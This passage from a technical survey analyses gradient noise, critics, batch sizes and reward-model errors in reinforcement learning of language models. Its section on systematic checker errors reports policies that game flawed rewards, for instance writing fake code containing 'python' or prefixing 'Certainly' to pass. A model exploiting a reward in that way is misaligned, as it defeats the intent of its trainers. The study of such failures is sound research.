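The proof starts with the squared length of the estimate, which is $R^2$ (at most 1) times the squared length of a sum of $H$ token gradients. Expanding the second factor gives one term for each token and one for each pair of tokens. The pair terms average to zero, because the next token's log-probability gradient averages zero whatever came before it. This leaves $H$ terms of at most $C$ each. If each step could earn its own reward, so that the total could grow with length, the limit on the variance would be proportional to $H^3$ instead of $H$.

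The bound on the noise scale grows in proportion to $H$ only if the true gradient $g$ doesn't shrink as answers get longer. This strong assumption holds in the 500-token example, where one token always decides the score. It fails when a solution of $H$ steps earns its reward only if every step is right. If each step has its own logit and is right 90% of the time, the whole solution succeeds with probability $P = 0.9^H$, and its noise scale without a baseline is $(1-P)/P$. This is 1.9 for 10 steps and about 38,000 for 100. The noise scale grows this much because the true gradient nearly vanishes, even though the variance stays within its limit.

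An upper limit on noise doesn't show that noise has to grow with episode length, either. Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, calculated the exact variance of the gradient estimate for simple linear control systems whose rewards add up over time. As episodes got longer, the variance stayed bounded if the system was stable and grew exponentially if it was unstable.

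Wei and colleagues measured the noise scale of a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, in their two simulated tasks. The simulator gave a single reward at the end of each episode.

| Task | 5 actions | 25 actions | 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| Running robot | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |

From the shortest episodes to the longest, length increased by a factor of 40 and the noise scale by factors of 41 and 28. Most of the increase in the noise scale came between 5 and 25 actions, so it did not grow in steady proportion to episode length. The squared magnitude of the true gradient also grew with episode length, thirtyfold for the pendulum and twofold for the robot, which limited the growth of the noise scale. The pendulum measurements come from runs with different batch sizes, so the shape of the pendulum curve is less certain than the fact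 that it rises.

At each length, the robot's noise scale was 4 to 11 times the pendulum's. The robot has six joints to control and the pendulum has one, though the tasks also differ in their physics and rewards.

### When a critic is worth having

PPO uses its critic as a baseline, but it can also bootstrap, which means using the critic's later predictions in place of the final score. An early token then gets credit for a rise in the predicted reward soon afterwards, and the random choices in the rest of the answer hardly affect that credit. But if the predictions are wrong, the average update points in the wrong direction, and more rollouts won't correct it.

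Wei and colleagues describe both effects with the cosine formula, in which bias adds a factor $c$, the cosine between an estimator's average gradient and the true one. If $\nu$ is the estimator's noise scale, then for a batch of $B$ rollouts,

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat{g}_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

If PPO has less noise than GRPO but a lower $c$, it can lead at small batch sizes and fall behind at larger ones. If $k$ is the square of the ratio of PPO's $c$ to GRPO's, the crossover comes at

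$$B^* = \frac{k\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - k}.$$

Some invented values show how this works.

| Estimator | $c$ | $\nu$ | Cosine at $B$ = 100 | Cosine at $B$ = 10,000 | GRPO overtakes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.91 | |
| PPO, heavy bootstrapping | 0.8 | 500 | 0.33 | 0.78 | About 2,200 |
| PPO, light bootstrapping | 0.95 | 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.91 | About 8,300 |

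Wei and colleagues tested the idea in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They compared PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes, using update rules that differed only in how they assign credit. In the mathematics task, a 3-billion-parameter model solved problems and a program checked the final answer. In the terminal task, a 4-billion-parameter model typed commands for up to 64 turns, and hidden automated tests determined the reward.

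The table gives average test scores in percent. The PPO columns differ in how much weight the actual final score has in the credit for the first token of a long answer. A lower weight means heavier bootstrapping.

| Task and batch size in rollouts | GRPO | PPO, weight near 0% | PPO, 14% | PPO, 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
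| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | Not tested | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | Not tested | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | Not tested | 39.1 | 38.5 |

As predicted, PPO led when there were few rollouts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. In mathematics, GRPO overtook the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO at 1,024 rollouts and matched the other versions. In the terminal task, it matched PPO at 2,048. In the control tasks, GRPO led or tied at the largest batch size in 15 of 18 comparisons. It generally needed larger batches to catch up when episodes were longer. On the pendulum, GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO at 4 episodes per batch when each episode had 5 actions, at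 256 when each had 25, and at 65,536 when each had 200.

For language models, the evidence that longer tasks delay the crossover is weaker. Batch size quadrupled at each step, and the terminal results come from one training run per setting. Against PPO with a weight of 14%, GRPO caught up between 256 and 1,024 rollouts in mathematics and between 512 and 2,048 in the terminal task, so the ranges overlap. Against PPO with a weight of 51%, GRPO caught up between 64 and 256 rollouts in mathematics, which is below the range for the terminal task. This difference may not be due to length, because the two tasks used different models and differ in many other ways.

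Wei and colleagues could test their explanation against measured gradients only in the control tasks. For the running robot, PPO's average gradient was less well aligned with the true gradient than GRPO's was at every checkpoint from update 500 on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons, so the critic didn't reduce the noise in the other 24. In the language models, the optimizer and slightly outdated rollouts also weaken the link between the gradient's direction and progress.

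Training a critic also takes computation, but in the terminal task, PPO with 128 rollouts per batch roughly matched GRPO with 512 and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO's scores with 18 to 29% less computation. A critic would be more useful if people had to score each rollout. These critics saw the reference solution or the hidden tests, and such help is rarely available for human preferences. In mathematics, though, a critic that saw neither did about as well.

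### More prompts or more answers

The batch size in rollouts leaves open how many prompts they come from. Choi and colleagues split the variance into two parts. One is the variance within prompts, $\Sigma_w$, which measures how much the gradient differs between answers to the same prompt. The other is the variance between prompts, $\Sigma_b$, which measures how much the average gradient differs from one prompt to another. If a batch of $B$ rollouts has $m$ answers to each prompt and the baseline is known in advance, its gradient has the covariance

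$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{\Sigma_w}{B} + \frac{m\,\Sigma_b}{B}.$$

With $m$ answers per prompt, a batch of $B$ answers covers only $B/m$ prompts. A second answer to the same prompt reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from sampling prompts. So if good baselines are available without extra computation, one answer per prompt is best.

Choi and colleagues tested this on a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 with automatically checked rewards. They computed the baselines beforehand from eight separate answers per prompt, so the baselines were equally good whether the update used one answer per prompt or eight. Using eight always gave a higher variance than using one. The gap was wider for a mixture of task types than for mathematics alone, as expected if the prompts in a mixture require more varied changes.

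GRPO computes the baseline from the other answers in the group, so it needs at least two answers per prompt, and with two the baseline depends on a single score. If the baseline is the average score of the other $m-1$ answers, and most of the noise comes from tokens that don't affect the score, the variance within prompts grows by a factor of about $m/(m-1)$. The table gives the variance at a fixed number of rollouts, relative to one answer per prompt with a known baseline. Its values are for an invented case in which the variance within prompts is nine times the variance between them.

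| Answers per prompt | Baseline known in advance | Baseline from the group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Not possible |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The best group size here is 4. In general it is about $1 + \sqrt{W/D}$, where $W$ and $D$ are the total variances within and between prompts, so the best group is larger when answers are long and full of irrelevant choices, and smaller when the prompts are diverse. Wei and colleagues compared group sizes on their mathematics model, using compressed gradients. For GRPO, 16 answers per problem came within 0.02 of the best cosine at every batch size. For PPO, which doesn't need a group, either small groups did best or group size made little difference.

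To get a good baseline without a large group or a full-sized critic, Choi and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the expected reward from the policy's own internal activations. The policy writes two answers per prompt, and each answer's baseline is computed from the activations for the other, so it is independent of the answer it applies to. On 92,000 automatically checked prompts in six areas, this method had lower gradient variance and better results than DAPO, a variant of GRPO, did with eight answers per prompt.

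### Prompts of middling difficulty

A group in which every answer gets the same score produces no update, because each score equals the average. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight answers, this probability is 0.8% when $p$ is 50%, 43% when $p$ is 10% and 92% when $p$ is 1%.

Such groups don't add noise, but they use up rollouts. If they make up half of a batch, the noise scale in rollouts roughly doubles. Half is a realistic proportion. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters tried about 38,000 mathematics problems eight times each. On 51.4% of the problems, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed.

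In *SPEED-RL*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) derive a limit on the signal from hard and easy prompts. For $N$ answers to a prompt with a success rate $p$ below 25% or above 75%, the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance of the estimate is less than $4Np(1-p)$. At a success rate of 1%, the prompt's noise scale is therefore at least 25 answers; it was 97 in the one-decision example. The theorem does not establish which success rate between 25% and 75% is best.

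In their method, the policy first writes four to eight answers per prompt, and it writes the full 24 only for prompts with mixed results. In most runs, the method reached target accuracies in mathematics two to six times faster, partly because it avoided generating useless answers. Since September 2025, the preprint has carried a notice that it contains an issue under investigation and that its results may change, so the theorem and the speedups are provisional.

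*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves a related result for automatically checked answers. The gradient from a group of answers can't be longer than a constant times the standard deviation of their rewards, and that standard deviation is highest when half of the answers are right. The limit applies to the whole sampled gradient, including its noise, so a long gradient isn't necessarily informative.

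Koyluoglu ran the most careful test, comparing random prompts with prompts from difficulty levels that had recently produced mixed results. Koyluoglu made this comparison in ten arrangements of prompts and answers and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The policy solved 37.5% of held-out problems before training. After training with 128 rollouts per step, it solved the following percentages.

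| Prompts × answers per prompt | Random prompts | Selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 4 | 40.87 | 42.94 |
| 16 × 8 | 41.43 | 42.30 |
| 8 × 16 | 41.45 | 42.25 |
| 4 × 32 | 41.59 | 42.53 |

Random prompts worked best with few prompts and many answers per prompt, while selected prompts worked best with many prompts and few answers per prompt. This fits the trade-off above. With random prompts and four answers each, 62% of groups gave no update, so the greater chance of mixed results alone justified sampling more answers per prompt. However, the differences between rows are small, and each figure averages only two runs.

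The results don't support the obvious explanation for the benefit of selection, which is that it removes groups without a signal. Across the ten arrangements, the share of these groups removed did not correlate with the gain in accuracy, although ten points are too few to rule out a moderate correlation in either direction. With four prompts per step, selection removed 55 to 96% of these groups but still did worse than random prompts in three of four arrangements. One possible reason is the variance between prompts, since four is a very small sample. Gains were larger when a step covered more levels of difficulty, but when Koyluoglu increased this variety directly, accuracy improved much less than expected from this pattern.

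Reward models give graded scores, so exact ties are rare, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a different problem. It gives a group whose scores differ by 0.01 as much weight as one whose scores differ by 1. With pass-or-fail rewards and up to 16 answers, the standard deviation of a group with both passes and fails is at least 0.24, which limits the distortion. In Wei and colleagues' pendulum task with 25 actions, where no such limit applied, the standard deviations of different groups came to differ by a factor of more than 600, and GRPO did worse with the division than without it. If small differences between a reward model's scores are mostly error, the division would amplify that error.

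### Noise that changes during training

In pretraining, the noise scale starts low and rises, but the 500-token example suggests that for a policy it falls and then rises again. With a baseline, the noise scale on a prompt is 12,700 at a success rate of 1%, 499 at 50%, and 12,700 again at 99%. Training is therefore noisy at the start on hard prompts and at the end on prompts that the policy has nearly mastered.

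Han and Yang studied the later phase in control systems small enough for exact calculation. Their policies choose an action by adding random variation with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a preferred value. The best policy has no randomness, so training shrinks $\sigma$. But the gradient of an action's log-probability grows as $1/\sigma$, and for a single step the noise scale grows roughly as $1/\sigma^2$. In their examples, training with exact gradients converged smoothly, while training with sampled gradients often began to oscillate near the optimum.

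In one system, a single inaccurate update made $\sigma$ so small that the policy collapsed. A larger batch only delayed the collapse, while exact gradients prevented it, which is good evidence that sampling noise was the cause. Nobody can run the same test on a large language model, because its exact policy gradient is infeasible to compute. Li and colleagues observed similar collapses in an 8-billion-parameter model. It learned normally for hundreds of steps, then the gradient suddenly became much larger and the scores fell. Their per-position baseline kept training stable, which is consistent with noise as the cause.

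In a language model, only the shrinking signal remains as a reason for the noise scale to rise near the optimum, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the output scores has a length of at most $\sqrt{2}$, however certain the policy becomes. A good baseline slows that rise, as the 500-token example shows, but doesn't stop it. In the control systems, Han and Yang found that an exact baseline could prevent the blow-up as $\sigma$ shrank, but that the blow-up could persist if the baseline's error stayed the same size. Rewarding the policy for staying random also helps, because it makes the best value of $\sigma$ greater than zero. However, a few bad updates can still push $\sigma$ far below that value and make training unstable.

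## How errors in a learned reward reach the policy

The last section assumed that every score was correct, so the noise came only from which answers the policy sampled. But reward models make mistakes. Some of these errors act like extra sampling noise, so using more rollouts averages them out, but others push every update in the same wrong direction, whatever the batch size.

### Two kinds of error

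Let $R(y)$ be the score that an answer deserves, and write the score it actually gets as

$$\tilde{R} = R(y) + \delta(y) + \varepsilon.$$

The error $\delta(y)$ is the same every time the reward model scores this answer. The error $\varepsilon$ is new each time, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying by the gradient of the log-probability and averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tilde{R}\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\right] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] + \nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\delta(y)].$$

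The fresh error doesn't change the expected gradient. It only adds $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[|\nabla \log \pi(y)|^2]/B$ to the variance of the gradient estimate from a batch of $B$ rollouts, so larger batches reduce it like any other noise. The fixed error adds its own term to the expected gradient, and that term doesn't depend on $B$.

In the earlier example of a 500-token answer, where only the first token mattered, the noise scale at a 50% success rate was 499 rollouts. Adding a new random error to each rollout's reward, with a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as that of the rewards, raises the noise scale to 999. Doubling the number of rollouts compensates for this. If the reward model instead always adds half a point for one of the two wordings at a single later token, the average gradient points 27° away from the true one at every batch size. The noise scale is still exactly 499, because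 the bonus increases the squared length of the average gradient and the variance by the same factor, so measuring the noise scale would not reveal the problem.

A reward model gives the same answer the same score each time, so strictly speaking all of its error is fixed. But a fixed error biases the gradient only if it correlates with choices the policy can make. If the model overrates some answers and underrates others without any pattern, the errors mostly cancel over the many different answers in a batch, just as they would if they were drawn anew each time an answer was scored. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for pass-or-fail rewards. It calls an error random if, given whether the answer is correct, the error doesn't depend on the prompt or anything else about the answer, and systematic if it does.

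### Randomly flipped rewards

Suppose a correct answer should get 1 and a wrong one 0, but each reward flips with probability $e$. The average reward is then $1-e$ for a correct answer and $e$ for a wrong one, or

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R] = e + (1-2e)\,R.$$

The constant $e$ has no effect on the average gradient, for the same reason that a baseline has none. What remains is the true gradient multiplied by $1-2e$. Its squared length shrinks by $(1-2e)^2$, so if the variance stays the same, the noise scale grows by a factor of

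$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}.$$

This factor is about 1.6 if 10% of rewards flip and 6.25 if 30% do. In the 500-token example, the noise scale rises from 499 to about 780 or 3,100, respectively.

The variance of the rewards stays the same at a success rate of 50%, because half of all rewards are 1 with or without flips. At other success rates, flips increase it. If $p$ is the success rate, the variance becomes $(1-2e)^2\,p(1-p) + e(1-e)$. When most of the gradient noise comes from tokens that don't affect the score, the noise scale grows by the following factors.

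| Success rate | 10% of rewards flip | 30% of rewards flip |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 10% or 90% | 2.6 | 16 |
| 1% or 99% | 15 | 134 |

Reward errors do the most harm on hard prompts. If the policy answers correctly 1% of the time and 10% of pass/fail labels are flipped, wrong answers that pass outnumber correct answers that pass by 11 to 1.

If the two kinds of mistake have different rates, $1-2e$ becomes $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that pass and $\rho^-$ the share of correct answers that fail. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a simplified version of GRPO and finds that the outcome depends on the sign of this number. If it is positive, errors only slow the rise of accuracy to 100%. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, accuracy falls to 0%.

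That is too optimistic for most practical training, which also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. When noise weakens the reward signal, the penalty doesn't weaken with it, so the two balance closer to that starting point. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove that with such a penalty, random flips lower the accuracy at which the policy settles, however long it trains.

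In experiments with automatic rewards, some models tolerate surprisingly many errors, but others don't. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a model with 7 billion parameters that learned from rewards reversed on 40% of the questions. It scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards, although the reversals left only a fifth of the signal. In the same study, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, which the theory doesn't predict. Wrongly passing an answer also tends to do more harm than wrongly failing one. The variance formula suggests that this is partly because there are more opportunities for false passes when most answers are wrong, so they add more noise.

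### Correcting for known flip rates

To try to undo the shrinkage, El Mansouri and colleagues first estimate how often a reward model errs. They set aside 20% of the training problems, take the known correct answers, and spoil half of them by changing numbers or adding bugs to programs. An answer passes if the reward model scores it above a threshold. They estimate $\rho^+$ as the share of spoiled answers that pass and $\rho^-$ as the share of correct answers that fail. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this gave 747 answers of each kind, which is enough to estimate the remaining signal to within roughly 20%, according to their error bound.

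During training, they replace each reward with

$$\hat{R} = \frac{\tilde{R} - \rho^+}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}.$$

With $\rho^+ = 0.1$ and $\rho^- = 0.2$, a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. A correct answer, which passes 80% of the time, averages 1, and a wrong one averages 0. This is enough for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. In ordinary GRPO, that division cancels this rescaling, so El Mansouri and colleagues divide instead by an estimate of the standard deviation without flips.

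In the first experiment, correct rewards were flipped at random and the algorithm was given the true flip rates. The table shows the GSM8K accuracy, in percent, of two small models trained with Dr. GRPO.

| False passes, false failures | Signal left | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.3 | | 65.7 | |
| 5%, 15% | 80% | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
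| 10%, 20% | 70% | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20%, 30% | 50% | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30%, 40% | 30% | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40%, 50% | 10% | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row, but it can't have removed the noise. With one pair of flip rates for the whole run, the group average cancels the subtraction of $\rho^+$ and leaves only the division. The division multiplies the signal and the noise by the same constant, so the noise scale doesn't change. It does change how much the rewards count relative to the penalty for drifting, so a developer might get much of the same benefit from a weaker penalty and a higher learning rate. The Llama results fit this explanation, because three of the corrected runs beat the run with perfect rewards, and repairing the damage from noise could not explain that. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction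 also acts as regularisation.

Later experiments used real reward models and estimated the flip rates. These rewards are learned, but the experiments test only how accurately the models identify correct mathematics or code, not how well they match human taste.

| Reward model | False passes | False failures | Qwen3-0.6B, before and after correction | Llama-3.2-1B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
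| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2% | 39% | 70.9 → 73.2 | 52.5 → 59.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM, mathematics | 22% | 32% | 72.6 → 74.9 | 64.0 → 68.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, code | 53% | 23% | 9.0 → 10.5 | 8.6 → 8.7 |

Some of these gains could be due to chance. In ordinary GRPO, correcting the rewards without adjusting the standard deviation should have no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the correction. When El Mansouri and colleagues tried this with the two mathematics reward models, accuracy changed by −3.7 and +0.8 points. Gains of two or three points are therefore hard to distinguish from variation between runs, though the gain of 6.7 points is more convincing. Gupta and Joshi add that these experiments left out PPO's limit on how far probabilities can change, and that restoring it raised the uncorrected results by about 6 points in a short test.

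The method's main assumption, that mistakes are random, is also doubtful for a learned reward. The method measures mistakes on deliberately spoiled answers rather than on answers the policy writes. If the reward model passes wrong answers because they are long and confident, dividing by the remaining signal also strengthens the push towards long, confident answers.

### Errors that the policy can learn

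Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers, and a program checked the answers. With a correct checker, the models' success rate rose from about 20% to 90%. They then introduced various errors into the checker.

Random errors by the checker mostly just delayed learning, even when it rejected half of all correct answers. Systematic rejections also mostly just delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid them. For example, one model learned to answer in Chinese when the checker rejected every answer in English.

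Systematic false passes did far more damage. In one run, the checker passed any answer containing the word "python", and the policy learned to write imitation computer code followed by an arbitrary number. Gupta and Joshi report a final success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When the word was "Certainly", the policy put it in front of otherwise sensible arithmetic and levelled off at 64.3% once nearly every answer passed and there was little left to learn from.

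To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared answers containing the trigger with the other answers the policy gave before training. A common trigger found mostly in bad answers led to collapse. When it was found mostly in good ones, learning continued for a while and then stalled. Rare triggers in bad answers usually disappeared before they could have an effect.

The overall error rate was a poor predictor of the results. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and progress stalled. When it accepted wrong answers on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the results were worse, especially for the larger model. Errors on both sides partly cancel, while one-sided errors teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate. Using a correct checker at one step in ten mostly fixed the stalls, but preventing the collapse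 required using it at half the steps.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), a study of models that reward themselves, also found that errors tied to the policy were much more harmful than independent errors at the same overall rate. But natural errors aren't always so easy to trigger. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programs checked by incomplete tests. In 12 to 14% of the groups where at least one program passed, every passing program was wrong, so the update rewarded only mistakes. Yet Gupta and Joshi list an experiment in which leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did not affect accuracy on held-out problems.

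A fixed error in the reward can even help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that training can get stuck on mediocre answers if they are much more common than excellent ones. A reward model that scores the mediocre answers too low then speeds up progress. Errors on answers that the policy almost never produces make little difference. So the angle between the average gradient and the true gradient describes a single update and may not reflect the result of the whole run.

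### Accurate scores that hardly differ

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still make the policy's training slow. Suppose it scores three lists of career advice at 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, in the right order. Its accuracy is perfect, but the policy's reward rises by only 0.002 when it switches from the worst list to the best.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the relevant quantity reward variance. It measures how much the scores differ among answers that the current policy is likely to give to the same prompt. Unlike variance in the gradient estimate, this variance is useful. Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount:

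$$t \ge \text{constant} \times (\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

If the reward variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly during training. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, however accurate the model is. A second theorem, for a policy with a separate adjustable number for every answer, shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every ranking wrong. The best reward model also depends on the policy, since one that gives a weak policy's answers clearly different scores may give all of a stronger policy's answers nearly the same score.

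In their experiments, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judges. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. They also made a version of ArmoRM that kept every ranking but shrank the differences between scores. They put all scores on a common scale so that a larger variance wouldn't just reflect larger numbers.

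| Source of the reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model, half of the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Reward model, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

A policy with 2.8 billion parameters then learned from each reward model. Measured by the original ArmoRM, the policy improved much more slowly with compressed ArmoRM than with less accurate reward models. One of the trained reward models worked better than the original ArmoRM for the first couple of epochs. After one epoch, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The average of reward variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

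These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful. Accuracy mattered more later in training, when policies trained with inaccurate reward models stopped improving sooner and sometimes got worse, which is known as over-optimisation. In another experiment, training with the public reward model that had the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate to produce the best policy.

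One remedy is to spread the scores further apart. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) does this within each group of answers, preserving their ranking and average score. But this also amplifies any errors in the scores, as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

### A limit on signal-to-noise

Razin and colleagues' theorems assume exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the slowness they describe. If every score shrank by the same factor, the signal and the sampling noise would shrink together and the noise scale wouldn't change, but fresh errors in the scores would stay the same size.

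Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, derive a limit for this case. They split the reward into a part that depends on the answer and fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. For $G$ answers to one prompt, with the signal defined as the length of the true gradient and the noise as the typical error of the estimate, they prove that

$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \le \frac{\sqrt{G \times \text{reward variance}}}{\sigma}.$$

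The true gradient can't be longer than the standard deviation of the rewards times the typical length of the log-probability gradient. The fresh noise alone produces an error of at least $\sigma$ times that typical length, divided by $\sqrt{G}$. The ratio of the true gradient's length to the error is therefore at most $\sqrt{G}/\sigma$ times the standard deviation of the rewards.

As stated, the limit is very weak, because the reward variance in it includes the fresh noise. It can therefore never be smaller than $\sigma^2$, and the right-hand side never drops below $\sqrt{G}$. The same proof gives a stronger result, because fresh noise contributes nothing to the average gradient. If $v$ is the variance of the part of the reward that depends on the answer, the noise scale of a prompt satisfies

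$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} \ge \frac{\sigma^2}{v}.$$

If real differences between answers have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the fresh noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise scale is at least 25 rollouts, before counting any noise from irrelevant tokens. For a single decision with a 50% success rate and a 30% flip rate, this lower bound is 5.25 rollouts, which equals the true noise scale.

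Wang and colleagues tested reward variance as a way to choose prompts, using automatic rewards. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a quarter of the prompts at each step. The model solved 21.1% of test puzzles when trained on the prompts with the highest reward variance, and 11.0% when trained on those with the lowest. Dropping low-variance prompts also helped in most of their other experiments. However, in a game where they could make moves succeed or fail at random, the advantage disappeared once 80% or more of the outcome was random. Reward variance is useful for choosing prompts only when it comes from differences between answers.

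### From label noise to a fixed error

Label noise is random, but a reward model learns from one particular set of raters' choices, and its parameters then stay fixed while it scores every rollout. Any errors it learned from the raters' random mistakes therefore affect all of those scores.

The invented reward model with $k$ features shows how large this effect can be. Its true weights are $w$, and when preferences are weak, $n$ comparisons determine each weight with an error variance of about $4/n$. The squared length of the total error is then about $4k/n$. Suppose the policy can change each feature of its answers equally easily. Its average gradient follows the learned weights instead of the true ones, and the cosine between the two directions is approximately

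$$c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{4k}{n|w|^2}}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{RM}}/n}},$$

where $\mathcal{B}_{\text{RM}} = 4k/|w|^2$ is the reward model's noise scale at the start of its training. The formula is the same as for a single batch of $n$ comparisons. With 1,000 features and raters who choose the better answer about 60% of the time, $\mathcal{B}_{\text{RM}}$ was about 16,000. A reward model trained on 16,000 comparisons would therefore point the policy about 45° away from what raters want, and one trained on 160,000 about 18° away. Biases that raters share would come on top of this.

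Sampling noise in the policy update multiplies this cosine by another factor, as in Wei and colleagues' formula for a biased critic. The table uses the policy noise scale of 499 from the 500-token example.

| Comparisons | Rollouts per batch | Cosine with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 5,000 | 0.67 |
| 16,000 | 50,000 | 0.70 |
| 16,000 | Unlimited | 0.71 |
| 32,000 | 5,000 | 0.78 |

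Doubling the number of comparisons helps more here than adding any number of rollouts. A real reward model probably needs fewer comparisons than this one, but the same limit applies. Once the batch is much larger than the policy's noise scale, almost all of the remaining error comes from the reward model.

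## Choosing batch sizes for reinforcement learning of language models

According to the original theory, batches waste many rollouts once their size reaches about the policy's noise scale, provided that the learning rate suits each batch size. Experiments from 2026 roughly support this for cautious training, in which the policy takes one step per batch. With more aggressive settings, batches began to waste rollouts at a size of a few thousand, although the noise scale was above 60,000. All the language-model runs described here used verifiable rewards, mostly for mathematics.

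### Scaling the learning rate with the batch

A fair comparison of batch sizes also requires changing the learning rate. With plain gradient descent, two steps have nearly the same effect as one step with twice the batch size and twice the learning rate, as long as the gradient hardly changes between the two steps. The learning rate should therefore grow in proportion to the batch size.

Adam needs a smaller correction because it already divides each gradient component by that component's typical size, as Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman explain in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021). If a component has a true value of $g$ and a variance of $s^2$ between examples, its typical size in a batch of $B$ is

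$$\sqrt{g^2 + \frac{s^2}{B}} \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{B}} \quad \text{when } B \ll \frac{s^2}{g^2}.$$

Below the noise scale, a batch four times as large halves the length of the gradient, so Adam doubles the useful part of its step without any change in the learning rate. The square-root rule also doubles the learning rate, so the useful part grows fourfold, in proportion to the batch. Above the noise scale, the gradient stops getting shorter and the rule is no longer justified.

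Hilton and colleagues call an algorithm batch size-invariant if such adjustments make it learn equally well from the same number of examples at any batch size. PPO isn't batch size-invariant even with the right learning rate, because it uses its old policy both to correct for the data coming from an earlier version of the policy and to limit how fast the policy changes. When PPO collects smaller batches, it replaces the old policy more often, so the same limit allows faster change.

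They solved this by measuring the limit from a separate reference, a running average of the policy's recent parameters, whose age they could hold constant. They tested the method on 16 video games, using rewards from the games, and made the batch 256 times smaller. The average normalised final score changed by only 0.052, or by 0.019 when one unusual game was excluded. Of the adjustments they tried leaving out, the learning rate adjustment mattered most. The method works only for batches below the critical size and for a single pass over each batch.

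### One step per batch of answers

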